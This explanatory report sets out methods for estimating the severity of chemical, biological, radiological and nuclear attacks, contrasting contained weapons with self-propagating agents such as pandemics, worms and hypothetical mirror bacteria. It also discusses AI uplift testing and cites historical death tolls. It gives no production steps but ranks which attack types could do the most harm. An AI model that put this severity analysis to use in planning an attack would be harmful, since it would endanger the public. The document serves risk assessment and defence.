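# Assessing the Severity of Contained and Self-Propagating Weapons of Mass Destruction

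## What severity means and how a weapon's harm can grow

Weapons of mass destruction can kill or injure far more people than ordinary arms. They are usually divided into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For most of them, an assessor can roughly judge the severity of an attack by counting the people the weapon could reach directly. This method fails for a disease that spreads from person to person, because the people infected at the release may be a tiny share of those who eventually fall ill.

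The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" is older than the atomic bomb. Cosmo Gordon Lang, then Archbishop of Canterbury, used it in 1937 with the bombing of Guernica in mind. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (Tuzmukhamedov, 2021), an introductory note to the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, dates the accepted United Nations definition to 1948. The UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments then listed atomic explosives, weapons made of radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. An atomic bomb dropped on a city is the clearest example. The General Assembly reaffirmed the definition in 1977.

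During the commission's debate, Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, proposed defining the category by scale alone. His definition, which TIME reported in *ARMAMENTS*, covered any invention that could kill and destroy "on the scale of a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake". This groups plagues with earthquakes, although they do harm in different ways. An earthquake kills people within reach of the shaking, whereas a plague can spread and kill people who were a continent away when it began.

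The label CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) covers the same kinds of weapon as the 1948 list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, uses it for threats of mass harm that involve any of the four kinds of material or weapon. For example, a release of nerve gas in a railway station is a chemical threat.

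### Severity, likelihood and expected harm

Severity is how much harm an event does if it happens. A factory explosion that kills 200 people has a severity of 200 deaths, whether such explosions happen every year or once a century. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens in a given period. If a factory explodes about once a century, the likelihood of an explosion is about 1 percent a year.

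Most definitions of risk combine probability and severity. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). Bengio and colleagues define it in nearly the same terms. Neither definition specifies how to combine the two. The most common way is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm, or the average harm per year. For the factory, a yearly probability of 1 percent times 200 deaths gives 2 deaths a year. Where an event can have several outcomes, the assessor multiplies the harm of each outcome by its probability and adds the results.

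Expected harm is useful because it puts unlike dangers on one scale, but it can hide large differences in severity. Suppose a second event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year and would kill 2 million people. Its expected harm is also 2 deaths a year. A fire brigade can plan for the factory, but nobody can plan for this second event in the same way, and a society that suffers it may not recover quickly. Expected harm alone doesn't distinguish the two, so an assessor also needs to know the severity.

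For deliberate attacks, analysts often split likelihood in two. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, a paper on how smaller wars might feed catastrophic risks, use what they call a standard model for terrorism:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

To take invented numbers, one attempt every ten years, a one-in-five chance of success and 1,000 deaths per success give 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000, or 20 deaths a year. Kempkey and colleagues use such models to find out which factor matters most, not to make precise estimates. The third factor, deaths per success, is a single number, which is a fair summary for a bomb of known size in a known place. It can mislead for a contagious disease, because a release might end after a handful of cases or kill millions. The average over those outcomes can depend almost wholly on the rare and very large ones,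 a pattern that statisticians call a heavy tail.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. If 10 percent of beginners complete a laboratory exercise using only the internet and 25 percent complete it with an AI model's help, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Uplift most directly affects the attempt rate and the success rate. Measuring it is not enough to estimate how many people a successful attack would harm.

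### Two ways for harm to grow

A contained attack directly harms only people exposed to what the attacker released. The direct toll is roughly the number of people exposed multiplied by the share of them who are harmed. Both depend on physical circumstances, such as how much material there was and how many people were nearby. People who were not exposed may still suffer from the panic or economic damage that follows.

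A contained weapon can still do great harm. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city, and a nuclear war could kill more people than all but a few epidemics have. But the direct harm from such a war grows only when people decide to launch more weapons.

A self-propagating agent multiplies in its victims and passes to new ones, so the harm can keep growing without any further act by the attacker. The starting quantity quickly loses importance. Suppose a release infects 10 people and each infected person infects two others. The next three rounds of infection bring 20, 40 and 80 new cases, and the tenth brings 10,240. If the release had infected 20 people instead, the outbreak would reach 10,240 new cases in the ninth round. Doubling the number of people first infected speeds up the outbreak by only one round, perhaps a few days or weeks.

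If each infected person instead infects only half a person on average, the original 10 cases lead to 5 more, then to 2 or 3, and the outbreak ends after about 20 cases in total. Both versions start with 10 cases, but the other grows to many thousands because it has a higher reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects.

Real epidemics do not keep doubling for ever, because people recover and become immune, they change their behaviour when they hear of an outbreak, and health services find and treat the sick. The number of people infected at the start also matters somewhat, since a very small outbreak can die out by chance. These are further reasons why the final toll depends on what happens after the release. After a contained attack, good medical care saves people who are already victims, whereas in an epidemic, each infection that doctors prevent in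 the first weeks also prevents all the later infections that would have followed from it.

Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are all contained, but biological weapons can be either contained or self-propagating. The 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons covers toxins, which are poisons, as well as living agents. Toxins cannot reproduce or cause transmissible disease, and they affect only the organisms exposed to them, according to a United Nations arms-control lexicon that Tuzmukhamedov quotes. In its direct effects, a toxin therefore resembles a chemical weapon. A 1970 report for the World Health Organization, which Tuzmukhamedov also cites, described biological agents as those whose effects depend on multiplication inside the target organism. But some infections multiply inside one person without ordinarily spreading to others. The legal category "biological" is therefore too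 broad to show how an attack's harm would grow.

### From Joy's essay to global catastrophic biological risks

The best-known early statement of the contrast is *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in Wired by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and one of its co-founders. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) posed a different threat from earlier technologies because their products could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but one self-copying machine can become many. He had seen a mild form of the problem in his work on computer networks, where runaway copying could at worst disable a machine or a network. He expected the damage to be much greater in the physical world.

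Joy also thought the newer technologies would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, who would need only knowledge. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear weapons, by his account, had required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activity.

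An assessor should consider self-copying and access separately, because a technology might be self-copying without being widely accessible, or the reverse. Self-copying affects severity, or how far the harm can go once it starts. Access affects likelihood, because it changes how many people could try to cause harm and how many would succeed.

Only parts of Joy's essay have held up. He judged it quite likely that molecular "assemblers", machines that build products atom by atom, would become possible within twenty years, and they did not. His claim that knowledge alone would be enough remains in dispute. Bengio and colleagues cite some experts who hold that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures are still obstacles for beginners. Joy also grouped biological weapons with the older technologies of the twentieth century rather than with the self-copying ones, which is odd because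 contagious diseases had been copying themselves through human populations for thousands of years. Of the self-copying things that worried him, pathogens are the only ones known to have killed people in large numbers, and later writers on the subject concentrated on them.

In 2017 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security defined a global catastrophic biological risk as an event in which biological agents could cause a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and private companies could not control even by working together (*Center for Health Security publishes first working definition*). If unchecked, it would cause great suffering and loss of life, and sustained damage to governments, economies, international relations or security. Natural pandemics, laboratory escapes and deliberate releases can all qualify.

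The definition depends on whether governments and companies acting together could bring the event under control, not on a number of deaths. This suits a kind of harm whose final size depends on the response, but it makes the category hard to apply while an event is under way. Unlike an explosion, whose size is mostly apparent at once, an epidemic that will kill millions can begin with the same few cases as one that fades. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, wrote in a commentary published with the definition that if a single biological event killed 100 million people in the next fifty years, there was a good chance that nobody would recognise its magnitude at the start.

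Later authors have set different thresholds. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, reserve the term for events that could severely damage human civilization and perhaps endanger its long-term survival. They regard COVID-19 as a warning of such events. *For the Good of the Globe*, an article on states' moral reasons to reduce these risks, similarly ranks the pandemic well below the catastrophes that might come, even though it puts excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at around fifteen million. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), classifies risks by severity separately from their causes. It calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential.

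A tenth "affected" could mean a tenth infected, impoverished or killed. Fifteen million deaths are about 0.2 percent of the world's population, but many times more people caught the virus, so whether the pandemic meets the threshold depends on what one counts. Indirect deaths could also take the total far beyond the toll of the disease itself. *No Place to Hide*, a study of how well different regions could withstand a global catastrophe, describes a severe pandemic in which hospitals fail, essential workers fall ill, supply chains break and food runs short.

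### Why testing AI models made the question practical

For years these distinctions mattered mostly to arms-control lawyers and public health planners. They became useful to AI companies when those companies began testing whether their models could help someone make a CBRN weapon. A company that finds its model could help has to decide how strong its safeguards should be, which is hard to do without estimating how much harm might result.

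Bengio and colleagues describe how three companies reached that point in 2025. OpenAI applied its "High capability" safeguards for the first time, to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking, as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the models had reached that level. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed a capability threshold, the level at which Anthropic's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to trigger the company's early warning for chemical and biological risk.

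The evidence behind these decisions was about ability. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Early studies of uplift found little or no effect, but they used small samples and models that soon went out of date. A later study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help compared with the internet alone. It used proxy tasks because a direct test could break national laws or the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Researchers in this field often measure help with a similar but harmless procedure, then have to guess how far the result applies to the dangerous one. They have also studied chemical risks less than biological ones.

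These tests measure, with wide uncertainty, whether a model makes some step towards a weapon easier, not how severe the harm would be. Kempkey and colleagues similarly judge that AI-assisted attack planning will probably raise both the attempt rate and the success rate, but that a rise in severity is only a realistic possibility because the physical barriers to carrying out an attack remain. Yet a 15-point uplift could matter far more for something that could start a pandemic than for a weapon that can harm a few hundred people at most, even though a test of ability would give the same figure for both.

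This raises three questions for anyone assessing such risks. How does the harm from a contained attack differ from the harm from a self-propagating agent, and how can assessors estimate each? Do the tools that governments and companies ordinarily use to rank risks reflect the difference? And does AI-assisted biological misuse need its own assessment framework, or would using existing ones more carefully be enough?

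## Classifying a scenario and choosing what to count

Before estimating an attack's severity, an assessor has to determine how its harm would grow and choose what to count. How the harm grows determines which calculation is suitable. The choice of what to count can change the answer more than tenfold, as it does in the statistics for COVID-19.

### Four questions about growth

The division between contained attacks and self-propagating agents is simple to state, but some scenarios have features of both. Four questions help to sort them:

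- Does the agent multiply inside a victim?
- Does it pass from one victim to another?
- Does it persist in the environment?
- Does it set off effects that spread, even though the weapon itself does not?

Unlike a poison, an infectious agent multiplies inside its victim. This usually delays the illness, because the agent needs time to grow, but it does not create new victims. In 2001, letters containing anthrax bacteria sent through the American post killed five people and infected 17 others. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls this one of the worst biological attacks in history. The bacteria multiplied inside all 22 people, but the attack stayed contained because anthrax does not ordinarily pass from person to person.

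Epidemiologists put toxins, which cannot multiply, in the same class as many infections. *Level of disease*, a set of course notes from Microbiology Class, defines a common-source outbreak as one in which an infectious agent or a toxin reaches a group of people from the same source. Its examples include hepatitis A among the customers of a Pennsylvania restaurant and leukaemia in Hiroshima after the atomic bomb. A virus, a toxin and the radiation from a nuclear weapon can therefore all produce the same pattern of harm.

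If an agent also passes between victims, how far it spreads depends on the reproduction number, R, according to *Types of epidemic*, a Columbia University glossary for students. An assessor can treat an agent with R below 1 as contained, provided the estimate includes some extra cases among people close to the first victims, such as relatives and nurses.

Material that persists in the environment can expose people for longer. Radioactive dust that settles on a town can harm someone who arrives a month later. The attack is still contained, because the harm comes from what the attacker released. However, counting only the people present on the first day would give too low a toll. Evacuation and cleaning can still reduce the number of victims.

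A weapon that does not spread can also cause harm that does, such as a financial panic or a famine. An assessor should estimate these effects separately from the direct harm because they depend on different factors. The number of people a bomb kills directly depends on its size and where it falls, while deaths from a subsequent famine depend on harvests, food stocks and trade.

### Checking the classification as cases appear

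Once people begin to fall ill, epidemiologists can check whether they have classified an outbreak correctly by plotting the number of new cases by day or week. This plot is called an epidemic curve. After a brief exposure to one source, such as a contaminated meal, the curve rises quickly to a peak and then tails off, according to a training course from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Most cases fall within one incubation period, the time between infection and illness. When a disease spreads from person to person, the curve tends to show a series of peaks about one incubation period apart, each taller than the last.

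If officials wrongly treat a contagious disease as contained, they will expect cases to fall after one incubation period, but a larger second wave will arrive instead. If they wrongly treat a contained disease as contagious, the second wave they expect will never come. Officials can also check who is ill. If a nurse who was never near the release falls ill after treating someone who was, that is strong evidence that the disease is spreading.

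The shape of the curve can wrongly suggest that a disease is spreading from person to person. In an American salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009, cases rose gradually for weeks before levelling off between mid-October and mid-December. The cases kept coming because customers were still eating contaminated peanut butter, but the early rise could have looked like person-to-person spread. New leukaemia cases also appeared in Hiroshima long after the bombing, because the disease takes years to develop after exposure to radiation. The CDC cautions that real curves rarely match the textbook shapes, because successive waves of infection overlap.

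None of this helps before an attack, when an assessor has to rely on what is already known about the agent. If nobody knows whether it would spread, it is safer to make a separate estimate for each case than to average the two, because the average would describe neither case.

### Nuclear winter

Nuclear weapons are contained, but most deaths from a nuclear war might occur far from any explosion. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, spread around the world, block sunlight and cool the ground for about a decade. Harvests would fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

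Published estimates for nuclear wars of several sizes come from combined models of climate, crops and fisheries. In the smallest war, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons, which kill 27 million people directly and put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Another 255 million people are without food by the end of the second year. In a larger war between the same countries, 500 more powerful weapons kill 164 million people directly, and 2.5 billion run out of food. A war between the United States, its allies and Russia kills 360 million directly and leaves more than 5 billion without food. In every scenario, famine threatens at least nine times as many people as the explosions kill.

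A nuclear war is best classified as a contained attack with spreading effects. Nuclear winter harms people whom the weapons did not reach, but the soot that causes it does not multiply. Unlike the toll of an epidemic, the harm therefore stays roughly in proportion to the size of the attack, at least until most of the world is already starving. Between the smaller and the larger war in South Asia, soot rises about ninefold and the number of people without food rises about tenfold. It is best to report direct deaths and famine deaths separately.

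The famine figures are much less certain than the direct ones because they depend on how people respond. They are based on the assumptions that countries stop trading food, that stocks run out in the first year, and that only half the grain normally fed to livestock goes to people. If people instead ate all of that grain, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone after the larger South Asian war. Sharing on that scale is unlikely, but the comparison shows how much of the toll would depend on decisions made after the war. An assessor who stopped counting when the explosions ended would miss the famine deaths, including those in countries where no bomb had fallen.

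### Computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies in many other countries in 2017, was self-propagating because it needed no further action from its makers after its release. Such an attack disables computers and harms people indirectly, for example when a port or a hospital cannot use its computers.

The number of infected machines is a poor guide to severity. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It also reached many computers elsewhere but did them little harm, because its makers had designed it to sabotage one kind of industrial equipment. An assessor needs to estimate separately how far a worm would spread and what it would do to each kind of system it reached. Unlike doctors, defenders can also send a repair to millions of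 machines within days.

Many cyberattacks do not spread. For example, a thief who breaks into one company's network and copies its files has carried out a contained attack. The label "cyber", like "biological", is therefore a poor guide to how harm will grow.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) judged that the ability to make one was probably at least a decade away, and some of the same scientists later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in an article for Think Global Health.

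Adamala and colleagues published the warning because they feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would often fail to stop mirror bacteria. Many of the natural enemies that control ordinary bacteria might fail too. The bacteria could then persist outside their hosts, spread through ecosystems like an invasive species, and infect people repeatedly. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out deadly infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They call their analysis necessarily uncertain, but most of them had begun as sceptics. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless convincing evidence of safety emerges.

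This case is difficult because the agent might multiply in the environment as well as in its victims. A person could catch the infection from the soil without meeting anyone who was ill. The reproduction number excludes such infections, so it might be below 1 while the harm kept growing. An assessor would also have to count damage to crops and wildlife. A steady flow of cases with no link between the patients would suggest that a model based only on human contact was wrong.

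The cases compare as follows:

| Scenario | Multiplies in victims | Passes between victims | Persists outside victims | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | No | No | Sometimes | Contained |
| Non-contagious infection | Yes | No | Sometimes | Contained |
| Contagious disease with R above 1 | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Self-propagating |
| Nuclear war | No | No | Yes, as fallout and soot | Contained, with spreading effects |
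| Computer worm | Yes, in computers | Yes, between computers | Yes, on unrepaired machines | Self-propagating among machines |
| Mirror bacteria (hypothetical) | Yes | Possibly | Yes, and might multiply there | Self-propagating |

### How this compares with Chin's dimensions

Chin describes catastrophic AI risks along seven dimensions. Four concern the cause: whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI causes it by working well or by failing, whether humans or AIs act, and whether one agent or several take part. The other three relate more closely to growth. "Linearity" separates direct paths to harm from those with feedback loops and cascades. "Reach" separates harm that stays mostly with those directly involved from harm that spills over to others. "Order" separates immediate effects from the effects that follow from them.

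Chin rates CBRN risks as linear, "internalized" (confined mostly to those directly involved) and first-order. The category evidently includes contagious agents, because Chin's discussion of a biological attack mentions measures to make a pandemic less likely or less severe. The ratings suit the anthrax letters, Chin's historical example, but not a pandemic. Infections that cause more infections form a feedback loop, which Chin lists as a feature of non-linear risks. A pandemic also harms people with no connection to the original attack.

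The mismatch matters in practice because Chin pairs linear risks with traditional management techniques and non-linear risks with other approaches, including methods that analyse a whole system. A company that relied on the CBRN rating could prepare for a pandemic as though it were a larger version of the anthrax letters. Chin also rates cyber offence as linear, internalized and first-order, although the historical example is Stuxnet, a self-propagating worm.

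In Chin's defence, the ratings may be meant to describe only the path from a capable AI model to an attack, which is fairly direct. Chin also acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and does not try to estimate severity. The dimensions become more useful if an assessor first splits the CBRN category by how the harm grows. The release of a contagious agent would then count as non-linear, and famine after a nuclear war would count as a second-order effect that reaches outsiders.

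### Deaths, illness and the length of an event

Most estimates of severity count deaths, partly because deaths are easier to define than illness. The anthrax letters infected 22 people, 5 of whom died, so their severity is more than four times as high if one counts infections instead of deaths. A count of deaths alone would also understate the severity of a disease that disabled many people but killed few.

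Deaths are also hard to count. The usual choice is between recorded deaths, which doctors or officials have attributed to the event, and excess deaths, which are all deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. In a pandemic, excess deaths include those caused directly by the disease and those that occurred because hospitals were full. *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), the World Health Organization's annual compilation of health data, puts excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 at 22.1 million, while countries reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths in the same period.

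The choice of years also matters. An earlier WHO estimate of 14.9 million excess deaths, reported in Global Issues' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19* (2022), covers only 2020 and 2021, but people often quote it as the toll of the whole pandemic.

| What one counts | COVID-19 deaths worldwide |
|---|---|
| Reported deaths, 2023 only | About 0.3 million |
| Reported deaths, 2020 to 2023 | 7.0 million |
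| Excess deaths, 2021 only | 10.4 million |
| Excess deaths, 2020 and 2021 (2022 estimate) | 14.9 million |
| Excess deaths, 2020 to 2023 | 22.1 million |

WHO estimates that there were 3.3 million excess deaths in 2023, and that by then there were about nine additional deaths for every reported one. The first figure in the table follows from these estimates. The largest figure is about 70 times the smallest, although all of them describe the same pandemic.

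A growing gap between recorded and excess deaths is a sign that recorded deaths have become unreliable. In 2020 there was nearly one additional excess death for each reported COVID-19 death. WHO attributes the much wider gap in 2023 largely to underreporting, because countries were testing fewer people. Many places also lack good death records in ordinary years. Usable information about the cause exists for only around 12 million of the about 61 million deaths worldwide in 2023.

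Excess deaths are the better measure for a large epidemic, but identifying victims one by one works better for a small attack. A release that killed 10,000 people would raise the world's yearly deaths by less than 0.02 percent, too little to distinguish from normal variation. Estimates of excess deaths also depend on a forecast of how many people would have died anyway, so two careful estimates can differ.

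When figures come from different sources, it is easy to confuse deaths in one year with deaths over a whole event. The units show the difference, since a figure in deaths per year cannot be the severity of an event that lasts several years. Righetti (2025) noticed this problem when comparing studies of past epidemics in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research group GovAI. Two of the studies appeared to measure deaths per year, and one listed COVID-19 at 2.5 million recorded deaths. Righetti puts the excess deaths over three years at 20 million, eight times as many. To make the studies comparable, Righetti assumed that each epidemic lasted two years, which doubles the yearly figures. The assumption is rough, but it is better than comparing a yearly rate with a total.

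If mirror bacteria became a permanent part of the environment, deaths would continue indefinitely, so an assessor would have to choose a period over which to count them and state that period.

### What COVID-19 cost

Lost economic output, like excess deaths, is a gap between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, so an estimate means little without its baseline and the years it covers. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the pandemic to reduce world output by a total of $13.8 trillion by 2024 (Moneim, 2022, *Global output loss from COVID-19 to hit $13.8 tln by 2024*). The head of the IMF later put the loss since 2020 at $3.3 trillion (Serrari Group, *IMF Reports $3.3 Trillion Global Output Loss Since 2020*). The economy may have recovered better than forecast, or the two figures may measure different things.

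Output also leaves out losses that appear much later. VoxEU's *Pandemic divergence* cites an estimate that school closures during the pandemic will reduce the affected pupils' lifetime earnings by $10 trillion, or about 12 percent of a year's world output. Most of that loss will come decades after the infections. The article also mentions the destruction of jobs and firms, which is harder to quantify.

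### Turning deaths into dollars

To compare deaths with economic losses, governments use the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, and is not the price of any particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $87.50 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one death on average.

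Righetti uses this figure of $8.75 million, which follows US government guidance. At that value, 10,000 deaths are equivalent to $87.5 billion. Other defensible values give very different results:

| Value of a statistical life | Basis | 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million | Scaled to incomes around the world | $13 billion |
| $3 million | $100,000 for each of 30 years of life lost | $30 billion |
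| $8.75 million | US guidance, as Righetti uses it | $87.5 billion |
| $14.2 million | US transport policy, 2025 | $142 billion |

The highest value comes from the US Department of Transportation, which raised its figure from $9.1 million for 2012 as prices and incomes grew. The lower values come from a review of alternatives by Righetti, who accepts that they may be more suitable for deaths around the world, because people in rich countries can afford to pay more to avoid risk. But scaling the value to income makes a poor person's death count for less. The choice of value can also determine whether a scenario is above or below a severity threshold that a law or company policy sets in dollars.

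The $87.5 billion covers only deaths, not illness among people who recover, lost schooling or economic damage. Righetti estimates the economic damage of an average pandemic at a further $0.57 million per death, which would raise the total for 10,000 deaths to $93.2 billion. That addition is probably too small, because smaller outbreaks cause more economic damage per death. Estimates from 2006 that Righetti cites put the first-year loss at 0.8 percent of world output for a pandemic that kills 1.4 million people and 2.5 percent for one that kills 14 million, so ten times as many deaths cause only about three times the loss.

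The method also fails at the other extreme. At $8.75 million each, the 5 billion famine deaths after the largest nuclear war would equal more than 400 years of world output. The value of a statistical life comes from how people weigh a slightly higher risk in a society that otherwise carries on as normal, so it cannot measure the harm of that society collapsing.

Dividing a total dollar value by the number of deaths is a quick way to find mistakes. Righetti expects an epidemic that takes off to kill about 2.5 million people, which at $8.75 million each is about $22 trillion. But one passage in the appendix gives $9 trillion, or $3.6 million per death. This is much closer to the $3 million alternative, so the figure may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation. A similar check can be applied to VoxEU's estimate that registered COVID-19 deaths, at $5 million each, were worth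 16.9 percent of a year's world output. This implies fewer than 3 million deaths, well under half the number eventually reported, because the article appeared during the pandemic.

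## Estimating the harm of a contained attack

The direct toll of a contained attack depends on how many people the weapon reaches, how likely each of them is to die, and how many of them doctors save:

Deaths = (people exposed × probability of death without treatment) − deaths that treatment prevents

Suppose an attack exposes 5,000 people, and each has a 4 percent chance of dying without treatment. With no treatment, 200 people die. If hospitals save 50 of them, the toll is 150.

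If the attack exposes 10,000 people instead and nobody receives treatment, 400 die. Doubling the number exposed doubles the toll.

Limited hospital capacity can make deaths rise faster than the number of people exposed. Suppose an attack would kill 200 people without treatment, and hospitals can save only 50, however many arrive. Doubling the number exposed then raises the toll from 150 to 350. An assessor who scales up from a small attack should therefore check whether hospitals could cope with a larger one.

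The 4 percent is also an average over people who face very different risks. For example, 500 people might have a 31 percent chance of dying and 4,500 a 1 percent chance, which gives 155 deaths in the first group and 45 in the second. Doubling the larger group would then add only 45 deaths. The toll doubles with the number of people exposed only if the additional people face the same average risk, so it is better to estimate each group separately and add the results.

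Usually, neither the number of people exposed nor the share of them who would die is known in advance. If 2,000 to 10,000 people might be exposed, and 1 to 8 percent of them might die, the toll could be anywhere from 20 to 800, a fortyfold range that a single figure of 200 would hide.

### What limits the total

Even when the estimate is this uncertain, the number of people the weapon can reach sets an upper limit on direct deaths. If 5,000 people are within reach, at most 5,000 can die directly. That limit is 25 times the central estimate, but an assessor can state it without knowing the chance of death.

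A contained attack has a ceiling on its harm because victims do not pass the harm on to others. Persistent material can raise the ceiling by reaching people who arrive later. The ceiling excludes indirect deaths, such as those from famine after a nuclear war.

### What past events show

Five well-known events, two of them accidents, show how much the factors vary.

| Event | Deaths | People counted as exposed or harmed | Share who died |
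|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima atomic bombing, 1945 | About 140,000 by the end of the year | About 350,000 | About 40% |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax accident, 1979 | At least 68 | 79 | About 86% |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | 3,787 (official count) | More than 500,000 | Under 1% |
| Tokyo subway sarin attack, 1995 | 14 | More than 6,000 | About 0.2% |
| US anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | 22 | About 23% |

A leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 50 times as many people as an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk. A far smaller share of the victims died at Bhopal, but many more people were exposed. At Hiroshima, both the number of people exposed and the share who died were high.

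The last column is a poor guide to the probability of death given exposure, because the records for different events cover different groups of people. The Hiroshima figure covers roughly everyone in the city. The figure for the anthrax letters, which the US Justice Department repeated when it closed its investigation in 2010, covers only people who died or fell ill. Health officials recommended a long course of antibiotics to about 10,000 others who might have been exposed. If all of them were exposed, the death rate among exposed people was about 0.05 percent rather than 23 percent.

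The antibiotics may also have saved some of those people, but nobody knows how many. Recorded deaths already reflect the effect of treatment, so an assessor who takes a death rate from a past event and then subtracts the lives that doctors would save counts the benefit of treatment twice.

The same problem arises with nerve gas. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack*, a systematic review of studies of sarin attacks in Japan and Syria, estimates that the attacks exposed at least 8,550 people. It counts 1,333 confirmed casualties and 11 deaths among patients treated on the day. Deaths were therefore 0.8 percent of confirmed casualties but 0.13 percent of those exposed. Both rates are rough because the studies had a moderate to high risk of bias and the Tokyo attack alone eventually killed more than 11 people.

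Death tolls can also change long after an attack. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (Sugiyama, Matsuoka et al., 2020) gives 13 deaths, while Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026) gives 14. The additional death is probably that of a woman whom the gas left paralysed and bedridden. She died 25 years later, in 2020, according to ETtoday's *東京地鐵沙林毒氣事件31週年 副站長遺孀：憤怒至今無法平息* (2026).

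A count of deaths would have left her out for most of those 25 years. Sugiyama and colleagues also found lasting effects among other survivors, based on questionnaires the survivors filled in each year from 2000 to 2009.

The Sverdlovsk and Bhopal figures are even less certain. Soviet authorities blamed the anthrax deaths on contaminated meat, and the cause stayed secret until the 1990s. An official report listed 68 deaths and 11 survivors, but another count found around 105 victims. If 68 of those 105 died, the share of victims who died falls from 86 to 65 percent. Mild cases are also the easiest to miss, and missing them makes a disease look deadlier than it is. For Bhopal, some estimates that include deaths in later years exceed 15,000, about four times the official count.

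### How the sizes of terrorist attacks vary

People remember these five events because they were unusual, so their average would be a poor guide to the next attack. A record that also includes small attacks is a better guide. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) used a database of more than 28,000 terrorist attacks in 187 countries between 1968 and June 2006, 9,101 of which killed at least one person.

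The 9,101 fatal attacks killed an average of 4.35 people each. The deadliest, on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people, about 7 percent of the total. If death tolls clustered around their average as people's heights do, an attack hundreds of times deadlier than average would practically never happen.

Clauset and colleagues found that the sizes instead follow a power law, a curve on which large events become rarer at a steady rate and never suddenly disappear. For attacks that killed at least 12 people, of which there were 547, the fitted curve is:

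Frequency of attacks with x deaths ∝ x^(−2.38)

The curve's exponent is 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06. On this curve, attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about 24 times rarer. The 547 attacks should therefore include about 23 with at least 120 deaths, and about one with at least 1,200. A record of this length would have roughly a one-in-four chance of containing an attack as deadly as the one on New York, so that attack, though extreme, fits the same pattern as the smaller ones.

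The distribution of death tolls from contained attacks can therefore have a heavy tail, even though each attack's toll is proportional to the number of people exposed. This may be partly because the model multiplies its factors. Most attacks reach few people or kill a small share of them, but a few reach many people and kill a large share.

Each attack can kill only the people within its reach, a number that differs from one attack to the next. The tail of the curve extends past this limit, and even gives a tiny probability to an attack that kills more people than are alive. An assessor can use the curve to judge how often large attacks happen and the exposure model to check whether a particular attack could be that large.

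Models of how often attacks happen are not enough to estimate how deadly an attack would be. Clauset and colleagues took a published model that predicts the number of terrorist incidents from features of a country's politics and economy, and adapted it to predict deaths. It predicted fewer than 10 deaths for every attack. Almost none of the features that helped predict the number of attacks in a country helped predict how deadly they would be.

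The estimate also depends on which past attacks it is based on. Attacks in the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) were much less common than attacks elsewhere, but killed or injured an average of 18 people, compared with 11. Their exponent was also lower, at 2.02 compared with 2.51, so a greater share of them were very large. A government in an OECD country that relied on the worldwide curve would underestimate that share.

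The record for chemical and biological attacks is much too thin for this kind of analysis. It contains only 19 attacks that killed or injured anyone, and the Tokyo attack accounts for 5,012 of the roughly 5,200 people harmed. The average number of people harmed per attack is 274 with Tokyo included and about 11 without it, compared with 19 for attacks with explosives.

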